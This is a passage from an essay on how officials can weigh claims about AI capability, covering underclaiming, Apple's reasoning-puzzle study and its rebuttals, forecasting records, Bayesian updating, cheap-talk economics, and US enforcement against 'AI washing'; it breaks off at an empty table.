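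Writers also underclaim when they stretch a philosophical argument into a claim about performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between words and the world outside language. The argument implies nothing about how well a system will translate or summarise, yet later papers cited it as if it were a measurement of performance. Dreyfus's remarks about "digital computers" were easy to misread in much the same way.

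Bowman's examples show that underclaiming happens, but ten papers are too small a sample to show how common it is. Bowman also thinks hype is still a problem, probably at its worst in company publicity and the media.

### Why underclaiming harms safety work

Bowman thinks it backfires when researchers who worry about a harmful system call it useless in the hope that nobody will deploy it. Suppose a company uses a model to sort job applications and finds that it picks out good candidates. A researcher then tells the company that the model understands nothing and discriminates against women. The company has seen that the first claim is misleading, so it has less reason to believe the second, which may be true. The people harmed are often not the users, so the users' own experience will not reveal the problem.

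Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for AI's risks. If AI could become dangerous as it becomes more capable, researchers and governments need to know how capable it already is. Bowman adds that accurate reporting would be just as valuable if those fears were unfounded, because money and people could then move to other work.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He limits the rule to failures because developers have good reason to repeat a success with each new model, but hardly anyone has a reason to check whether an old failure persists. An official could apply the same rule to a briefing paper in a few minutes.

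### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent claim about the limits of AI came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A model may have seen the questions in a standard mathematics test during training, so the team used four puzzles that it could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

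Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but most of the models scored close to zero by eight or nine. As they neared the point of failure, the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. They also did no better when the researchers gave them the method and asked them only to carry it out.

Some commentators drew sweeping conclusions. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treated the result as a serious blow to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* concluded that their reasoning is often "just advanced autocomplete with extra steps". Shojaee and colleagues also made strong claims but acknowledged that the puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

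Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month, in a comment that Lawsen says an AI model, Claude Opus, mostly wrote. It made three main objections:

- **Impossible puzzles:** in another of the games, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve it, yet the models scored zero for failing.
- **Length:** the Tower of Hanoi test required a full list of moves, and models sometimes broke off, remarking that they wanted to keep the answer short.
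- **Format:** when Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded. Lawsen ran too few trials to give firm figures.

Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed them, but noted that the models had mostly failed already with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Lawsen's objection about length was weaker, because by his own corrected estimate the models had enough space to list the moves for about 12 disks. The team also found that in the eight-disk puzzle the first mistake came around move 40 of 255, long before space could run out.

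Whether the program should count depends on what the test is for. Apple's team compared its test to a mathematics exam that bans software because the teacher wants to see whether students understand. That is a fair reason for the experiment, but a ministry that needs a problem solved has no reason to stop the system from writing a program.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results partly supported both sides. Gemini solved the river-crossing puzzle with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. In the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not explain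 the failure.

A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model hasn't stopped reasoning. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will finish the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% and the eight-disk puzzle 8%.

Real models do not fit this simple calculation well, because their errors are not independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up until they cause a wrong answer. Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and falls on long ones. Their formula needs only two numbers for each model and prompt, roughly a noise rate and a count of plausible wrong answers. It matched most results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three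 models tested.

In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) still found that single models failed the Tower of Hanoi at about seven or eight disks. A month later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, more than a million moves, without a mistake. It got past the limit by splitting the task into single moves and taking a vote among several answers to each. Long procedures remained hard enough for a model working alone that *LEAD* (2026) used the Tower of Hanoi without tools to study the problem.

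Apple's team had found a real but narrow limitation. The models of early 2025 could not carry out a few hundred simple steps without an error when working alone and without tools. That would matter to a firm that wanted a model to copy out a long ledger unaided, but it was poor evidence about hard mathematics or about systems that can check their own work. Under Bowman's rule, anyone who cites the paper in late 2026 should say that it tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their makers have since replaced.

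### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts are easier to score than general remarks about what AI cannot do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

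The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
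| The score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025, a month after Apple's paper appeared. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times. One such event could be bad luck, and the four results are not independent, because they all came from progress in the same few language models. The participants also made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even so, both groups expected much slower progress than actually occurred.

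In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year of these contests, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

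The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The tournament therefore does not show that people who fear an AI catastrophe are better forecasters. Whether someone was right or wrong about the olympiad is little reason to trust or distrust their estimate of the risk of human extinction.

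### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and the public. Its second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. It asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to AIgazine, the panel put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the top quarter putting the chance by 2040 at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

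AI overtook some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts within months. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

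A reader of that report pointed out that the jump is less dramatic than it looks. The set has 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 was therefore far better than any single earlier model, but the number of problems that at least one AI could solve rose by only two.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to handle by the end of the year. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and one version of its measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes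 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Good forecasters should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because if they knew which way they would move next, they could move now. One upward revision proves little, but several in a row would suggest that the panel's initial estimates are too low.

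Forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the two on the same kinds of questions, also proved too slow. In early 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to win by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that an early win would mean little, because many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and because with many AI systems competing, one may win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objections are reasonable and came from members of the panel.

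Good Judgment also wrote that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets, which depend more on judgement. About half a year later, in July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system had ranked above the superforecasters on those questions, and that several were statistically level with them overall. These results don't show that AI is better overall, and the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions because it last collected their predictions in 2024.

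*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) overstates the case when it describes organisations as relying on forecasts that "consistently underestimate near-term progress". In a survey of 421 people about progress in 2025, the median forecasts were mostly close. It helped that some respondents answered after OpenAI's o3 model had sharply raised several scores. The respondents were also an unusual group. Most had come through X or a newsletter about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

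### Tests or practical effects?

A sceptic might reply that forecasters have underestimated AI only on tests, which need not predict useful work. The tournament's most surprising AI results were all test scores, so they cannot settle this objection. The 2025 survey can help address it because it also included questions about money and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

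| Measure | Starting point | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
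| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This evidence suggests nearly the opposite of the objection. The forecasters were more bullish about AI than nearly anyone, and they were roughly right about most of the tests, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. But revenue also grew nearly fivefold, while many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the actual figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024.

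But revenue is only a rough measure of practical effect, because a firm may pay for a system that later disappoints it. The same forecasters expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Outside the survey, Hinton's advice about radiologists and the promised dates for driverless cars overestimated how much effect AI would have and how soon. Forecasters have therefore both underestimated and overestimated practical effects, and far fewer forecasts about these effects have been resolved than forecasts about tests.

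Some forecasts about risk were also too low. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents had focused on whether a model could invent a new kind of threat and overlooked how much it might help a beginner with a known one.

Government action has also nearly outpaced the panel's forecasts. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count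 because Anthropic had already released the models. The criterion was clear and the question remains open, but anyone who had planned on governments not intervening for several years was badly surprised.

Most of the panel's questions about practical effects will take much longer to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median expert forecast of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and 1.65 million if it progresses slowly. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, and even then at most one of the two conditions will have been met.

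### Do people simply discount new technology?

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in both climate technologies that the Forecasting Research Institute reports, which suggests that they had no general habit of doubting new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 320,000 tonnes that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

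Domain experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in each of these cases. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The experts' better results on AI are therefore weak evidence that they understood it better. They may just have been more hopeful about new technology in general.

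People may have overestimated hydrogen and underestimated AI because they expect most technologies to improve at a moderate pace. Hydrogen moves more slowly than that because it needs expensive plants, cheap electricity and buyers willing to commit for years, while AI test scores can jump as soon as a company finishes training a new model. The investment that followed ChatGPT probably widened the gap between forecasts and AI test scores, and few people in the summer of 2022 could have known how large that investment would be.

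A few dozen forecasters in the 2025 survey explained their answers about Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some argued from how difficult the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in computer hacking. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. They also failed to beat a rule that nothing would change, mainly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change would have worked very badly for AI test scores.

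Forecasts for two climate technologies and four AI tests are too few to rule out that superforecasters discount AI in particular. Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened before, and AI's long record of missed dates would have lowered their estimates. But a general distrust of novelty does not fit their hydrogen forecasts, which were too optimistic about price. A government that raised all its technology forecasts to make up for the misses on AI would have planned for even cheaper hydrogen and been less accurate.

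## How much should a claim from an interested party change a belief?

A ministry that does not fully trust a developer still has to decide how far to move when the developer announces something. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

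**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The ministry from the earlier example thinks it 20% likely that a model can do junior audit work reliably, and then hears the developer announce that it can. The ministry puts the probability of this announcement at 0.9 if the claim is true and, because the developer needs customers, at 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the ministry's belief from 20% to about 27%.

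Next, a well-known critic dismisses the claim. The critic dismisses such claims with probability 0.7 when they are true and 0.9 when they are false, so belief falls only to about 23%. Finally, the model passes an independent laboratory's test, which a capable model would pass with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.1.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
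|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Developer announces the capability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Critic dismisses it | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 23% |
| Model passes an independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 70% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. If 200 of 1,000 models like this one can do the work, the developer announces the capability for 180 of them and for 480 of the other 800, so 180 of its 660 announcements, or 27%, are true. The critic dismisses 126 of the true announcements and 432 of the false ones. About 101 of those 126 models and 43 of those 432 then pass the test, so 101 of the 144 that pass, or 70%, can do the work.

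The developer and the critic changed the ministry's belief so little because each would probably have said the same thing whether or not the announcement was true. It would have been much more informative if either had said the opposite. If the critic had accepted the announcement, which it would do with probability 0.3 if the announcement were true and 0.1 if it were false, the odds that it was true would have tripled, raising the ministry's belief from 27% to 53%.

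The probabilities in the example are invented, and a real ministry would have to estimate its own. The best evidence is the developer's record of claims about capabilities that were later tested. If the developer announced 18 of 20 capabilities that proved real and 12 of 20 that did not, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Although 18 of those 30 announcements were true, the ministry should not give the next one a 60% chance of being true. That figure applies only when half of all the capabilities in question are real, and the ministry started by assuming that a fifth were.

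The probability of a false announcement is the harder of the two to estimate, and it makes a large difference. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the announcement would raise belief only to 22%, but if it were 0.3, belief would reach 43%.

### Why not just halve every claim?

A rule such as "halve every claim" is simpler to apply, but it ignores how plausible the claim was beforehand. Under this rule, the ministry assigns a 50% probability to anything a developer presents as certain. Suppose the developer announces that its model can audit a multinational bank without supervision, which the ministry had thought 1% likely. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, belief should rise to 1.5%, but the halving rule raises it to 50%. Now suppose the developer announces that the model can add up a column of figures, which the ministry had thought 90% likely. With the same likelihood ratio, belief should rise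 to 93%, but the rule cuts it to 50%, so the ministry becomes less confident after receiving evidence for what it already believed.

Restricting the halving rule to claims from interested parties would still be too generous to the developer in the example, whose announcement justifies 27%.

### Ten articles about one press release

Suppose ten newspapers report the developer's announcement. If the reporters worked from the press release, they would have written the same articles whether or not the model could do the work. Each article then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief should stay at 27%. An official who instead counted each article as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and end up 94% sure.

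An article adds evidence if the reporter did something whose result depends on the model, such as giving it a set of accounts to check. Officials can multiply likelihood ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true. In practice, this means asking what each source would have said if the claim were false.

Expert testimony can have the same fault. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, who gave 15 hours of testimony, overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. People who share investors, employers and sources of information tend to agree even when they are wrong, so a senator who heard a dozen of them say the same thing had much less evidence than a dozen independent witnesses would have provided. Agreement between rivals is better evidence,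 for example when a competitor confirms that a model works despite having every reason to belittle it. Leach, a critic of the industry, also writes that AI models copy rather than learn. That claim about capability needs its own discount because Leach has a position to defend, but the count of witnesses does not depend on it.

Critics and promoters can also share a source. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argued that many critics of AI assumed that the systems worked as advertised and went on to worry about the consequences. They took up the historian Lee Vinsel's word for this, "criti-hype". One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose supposed power to influence voters caused great alarm. Its product turned out to be barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores. A worried critic who has relied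 on a company's own brochure provides no independent confirmation of what is in it. (Companies also issue warnings about their own models, and those can serve as publicity.)

Dismissals need the same treatment. If ten critics reject the audit claim and the ministry counts them separately, its belief falls from 27% to about 3%. That would be reasonable if all ten had examined the model. If they all cite one study of an older model, their dismissals count as one piece of evidence at most. A critic who would dismiss any model gives the ministry no information, and neither does an enthusiast who has liked every model.

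### When talk is cheap

Economists have studied why even a clever listener learns so little from an interested speaker. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. Both know that their interests differ, and the sender can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies. The receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more alike.

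In a simple version of their model, an AI system's true success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the developer wants the ministry to believe a figure ten points above the true one. The ministry cannot take exact figures at face value, because a developer whose system succeeds 50% of the time would say 60%. But it can believe the words "low" and "high" if the line between them is at 30%. On hearing "low" it assumes 15%, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" it assumes 65%. A developer whose system succeeds exactly 30% of the time wants the ministry to believe 40%. Both answers miss that by 25 points, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. Developers with weaker systems prefer "low", because "high" would overshoot the figure they want by even more, and those with stronger systems prefer "high".

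So two words remain believable when the developer wants ten extra points. If it wanted only two extra points, as many as five could be believable. If it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would be informative.

This depends on the developer not wanting the ministry to overestimate its model. That is realistic for a firm bidding for a ten-year contract, since it will have to deliver what the ministry expects. It is less realistic for a founder who plans to sell the company next month and wants everyone to believe the highest possible figure. If making a claim has no direct consequences for the founder, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the ministry's belief. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can only "babble", or send uninformative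 messages.

The ministry's ratio of 1.5 therefore assumes that something restrains the developer a little, such as the fear of losing a customer. An official could find out what the developer would lose if the ministry believed the claim and it proved false. If the developer would lose nothing, the announcement should not change the official's mind.

### What silence tells a buyer

When a statement is easy to check, the speaker's main choice is whether to make it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. A buyer who can tell that something is missing should assume it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

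In a simple example, five developers have models that score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a test. If a developer withholds its score, the ministry assumes it is the average of the scores that could be hidden.

1. If nobody publishes, the ministry assumes that each model scores 3. The developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing.
2. The hidden scores are now 1, 2 and 3, so the ministry assumes 2. The developer with 3 publishes.
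3. The ministry now assumes 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 1 has nothing to gain, so the ministry knows what its silence means.

People do not quite behave like this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran much the same game in a laboratory with 324 people. Senders drew a number from 1 to 5, chose whether to reveal it, and earned more when the receiver guessed high. About 95% of those with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Many people who hid low numbers as senders still guessed too high as receivers when the sender revealed nothing.

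The players took part in 45 rounds, and experience alone did little to help. They behaved as the theory predicts only when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving them overall statistics late in the session did not have the same effect. A public official who buys one large computer system every few years gets almost no such feedback, and will probably assume that whatever a supplier leaves out is better than it is. Keeping a file of what suppliers left out and what the department later discovered would provide some feedback.

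In the audit example, the ministry would have learned more from silence than from the announcement. The developer stays silent with probability 0.1 if the model can do the work and 0.4 if it cannot, so silence divides the odds that it can by four and lowers the ministry's belief from 20% to about 6%. But the ministry would have to notice the missing announcement, which is easier to overlook than a press conference.

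Silence is also harder to interpret when the speaker may not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the chain of disclosures breaks down in that case. A developer that has published no figure for repeated attempts may be hiding a bad one or may never have measured it. Asking "have you run this test?" helps, because a false answer is easier to expose than a misleading silence. But Jin and colleagues mention earlier work by Matthews and Postlewaite showing that sellers may avoid testing a product so that nobody can demand the results. A buyer can get around this by making the test a condition of purchase.

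### Exaggeration that fools nobody

Most claims about AI fall between talk that has no consequences for the speaker and facts that can be checked. A developer can exaggerate, but may suffer for it later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analysed such claims and found that almost every speaker exaggerates, even though doing so has a downside for them and the listener expects it.

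Suppose every developer adds ten points to its model's success rate, and the ministry, knowing this, takes ten points off. The ministry isn't misled, but its fixed discount helps to sustain the exaggeration, because if one developer honestly reports 60%, the ministry will assume 50%.

Reported rates also cannot exceed 100%, so developers with true rates of 90%, 95% and 100% all report 100%, and the ministry cannot tell them apart. In Kartik's model, weak senders reveal themselves through their modest claims, while strong senders all make the highest claim. A near-perfect reported rate is therefore less precise than it sounds, and a developer that reports 62% has probably told its customers more about its true rate than one that reports 99%.

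Kartik's main variable is how much someone loses by lying. As that loss rises, claims approach the truth, and as it falls towards zero, they become extremely inflated and reveal very little. The size of the loss also affects who should make a decision. A regulator could let developers certify their own models, or it could ask them for information and decide for itself. Wouter Dessein had earlier found that if liars lose nothing, asking and then deciding is better only when the two sides' interests are far apart. Kartik found that once liars lose enough, it can be better whatever the gap between their interests. So a regulator that can punish false statements has a stronger case for making the decision itself.

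Receivers in Kartik's model are never systematically deceived, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence on how people interpret silence. Real audiences probably correct too little for exaggeration, so exaggerating benefits the speaker more than the model implies.

### Do penalties make claims more believable?

In the audit example, the developer would announce with probability 0.6 even if the claim were false. If a new penalty cut that to 0.2, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the same announcement would raise belief from 20% to 53%. The penalty might also deter some honest developers from announcing. If it cut the probability of a true announcement from 0.9 to 0.7, belief would reach 47%, compared with 27% without the penalty. Honest developers have a reason to want such penalties, since people would believe them more.

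US regulators have begun to punish false claims about AI, which they call "AI washing". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first two cases, both against investment advisers, in March 2024, and its chair issued a public warning the same day (Fortune, 2024). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Delphia had claimed that its AI could spot successful companies and trends before they took off, while Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these statements false or misleading. The firms settled, with fines of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively (Fund Directions, *Avoiding SEC 'AI washing' penalties*).

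Later that year the SEC charged Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the case as a sign that the agency would pursue false AI claims by businesses of any size. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking restaurant orders. Presto had not told investors that another company owned the technology, or how often people had to step in.

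The most serious case concerns Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases using AI. In April 2025 the SEC accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising over $42 million through false statements about the technology (*Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). The Department of Justice brought two criminal charges, each carrying up to 20 years in prison, alleging that teams of workers, later helped by simple bots, made purchases that Nate attributed to AI. Leiva (2025), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, describes these as the two agencies' first AI-washing cases under the Trump administration. The claims against Saniger are allegations, unlike the findings in the settled cases.

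The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, has brought cases over claims about what AI products can do. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed like a human lawyer, and agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making such claims without evidence. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, but that case concerned misuse rather than exaggerated capability.

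EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. The article names no companies. The SEC's total enforcement actions fell 40% in two years, with 583 in the financial year 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders say the number of cases is a poor measure of success, and the totals do not show how many involved AI.

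A fine of $225,000 is a weak deterrent on its own. If a developer stood to gain $1 million from a false claim and had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $22,500. Prison is a much greater threat, but prosecutors have to prove intent, so it mostly deters outright fraud. Saniger allegedly passed off human work as AI, but a developer that tested its model on tidy files and called it ready for any office would be much harder to prosecute.

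These laws also mainly protect investors and customers. In August 2026 the SEC filed settled charges against a start-up called GenesisAI and its former chief executive (*GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026). The case was about the company's revenue forecasts, valuation and customer demand rather than AI. According to the SEC's complaint (2026), GenesisAI told investors that it was worth $7.5 million in 2019 and more than $204 million by June 2022, without enough analysis to justify the figures. A ministry should not assume that a regulator that has examined a company's accounts has also checked its technical claims.

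Developers can avoid penalties by making claims so vague that they can hardly be false, such as "our model transforms auditing" instead of "our model completed 90% of these workpapers." In an extension of Kartik's model, senders may make vague statements or say nothing without penalty, and a sensible receiver is suspicious of both. An official can ask the developer to restate the claim with a number, a task and a date. If the developer refuses, the official should treat the vague claim much like silence.

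No regulator fines critics for wrongly calling a system useless. That may be right, since critics rarely use such claims to get anyone's money. But it means only reputation restrains underclaiming, and the law gives no extra reason to believe a critic's dismissal.

### A discount that officials already use

The British government already requires departments to discount their own optimistic claims about proposed spending. *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, defines optimism bias as the demonstrated tendency of appraisals to be too hopeful about costs, benefits and timing. Departments must correct for this bias explicitly, at the outset, by raising their estimates of cost and time and lowering their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of the correction on the average gap between their own past forecasts and the results for similar projects. If a department's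 past computer systems cost 60% more than planned on average, it should add 60% to its cost estimate for the next one.

A department without such a record can use generic figures from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which draws on engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past projects.

| Type of project | Extra time | Extra capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
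| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Planners start near the top of the range and move down as they deal with particular risks. A software project with a budget of £10 million and a schedule of 24 months would start with estimates of £30 million and 37 months. If the department then ran a successful pilot, it could justify adding less. Estimates for ordinary office blocks need far less correction than those for new software, because builders have put up thousands of office blocks.

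The figures are old. The Treasury's web page for the guidance, *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), lists no update since publication, and the underlying study predates modern AI by two decades. The table also covers time and capital cost but not benefits, and capability claims are mostly about benefits. A department buying an AI system would need its own record of what suppliers promised and what their systems did.

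The Green Book's method for finding a cautious cost estimate is close to reference-class forecasting, which means judging a new project by the results of similar past projects rather than by its planners' account. To find a cost that a road has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, an official collects comparable roads, ranks them from lowest to highest cost and takes the cost nine-tenths of the way up the list. The official does not need to know why roads overrun, or to assume that the planners are dishonest, since sincere people also overlook what might go wrong.

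### Which past cases should count for AI?

The method works for roads because there are many of them and people broadly agree on which ones are alike. Neither is true of AI. An official who wants a starting belief about the audit claim could look at several sets of past cases:

- **Technologies that attracted large promises**, such as gene therapy and nanotechnology, suggest a low figure, though scholars often chose those cases because they had disappointed people.
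- **Dated predictions about AI**, such as Simon's ten years to a chess champion, suggest long delays.
- **Forecasts of AI test scores since 2021** suggest the opposite, because forecasters often expected too little.
- **The same developer's past claims about finished models** are the closest match, but there may be only a handful, and few of them independently tested.

Each group in the debate can pick the reference class that suits it. A developer will cite test scores and a sceptic will cite AI winters, and both are real history. Some collections of cases cannot serve as a reference class at all. Raji and colleagues examined 283 cases of harm from AI and related systems, which show how such systems fail. But they selected the cases because the technology had failed, so the collection can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

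The choice of past cases matters a lot at first and less as good evidence comes in. The table shows three officials who start with different beliefs about the audit claim and then receive the same evidence. The last column adds a second independent test as good as the first.

| Starting belief | After the announcement | After the critic and the first test | After a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
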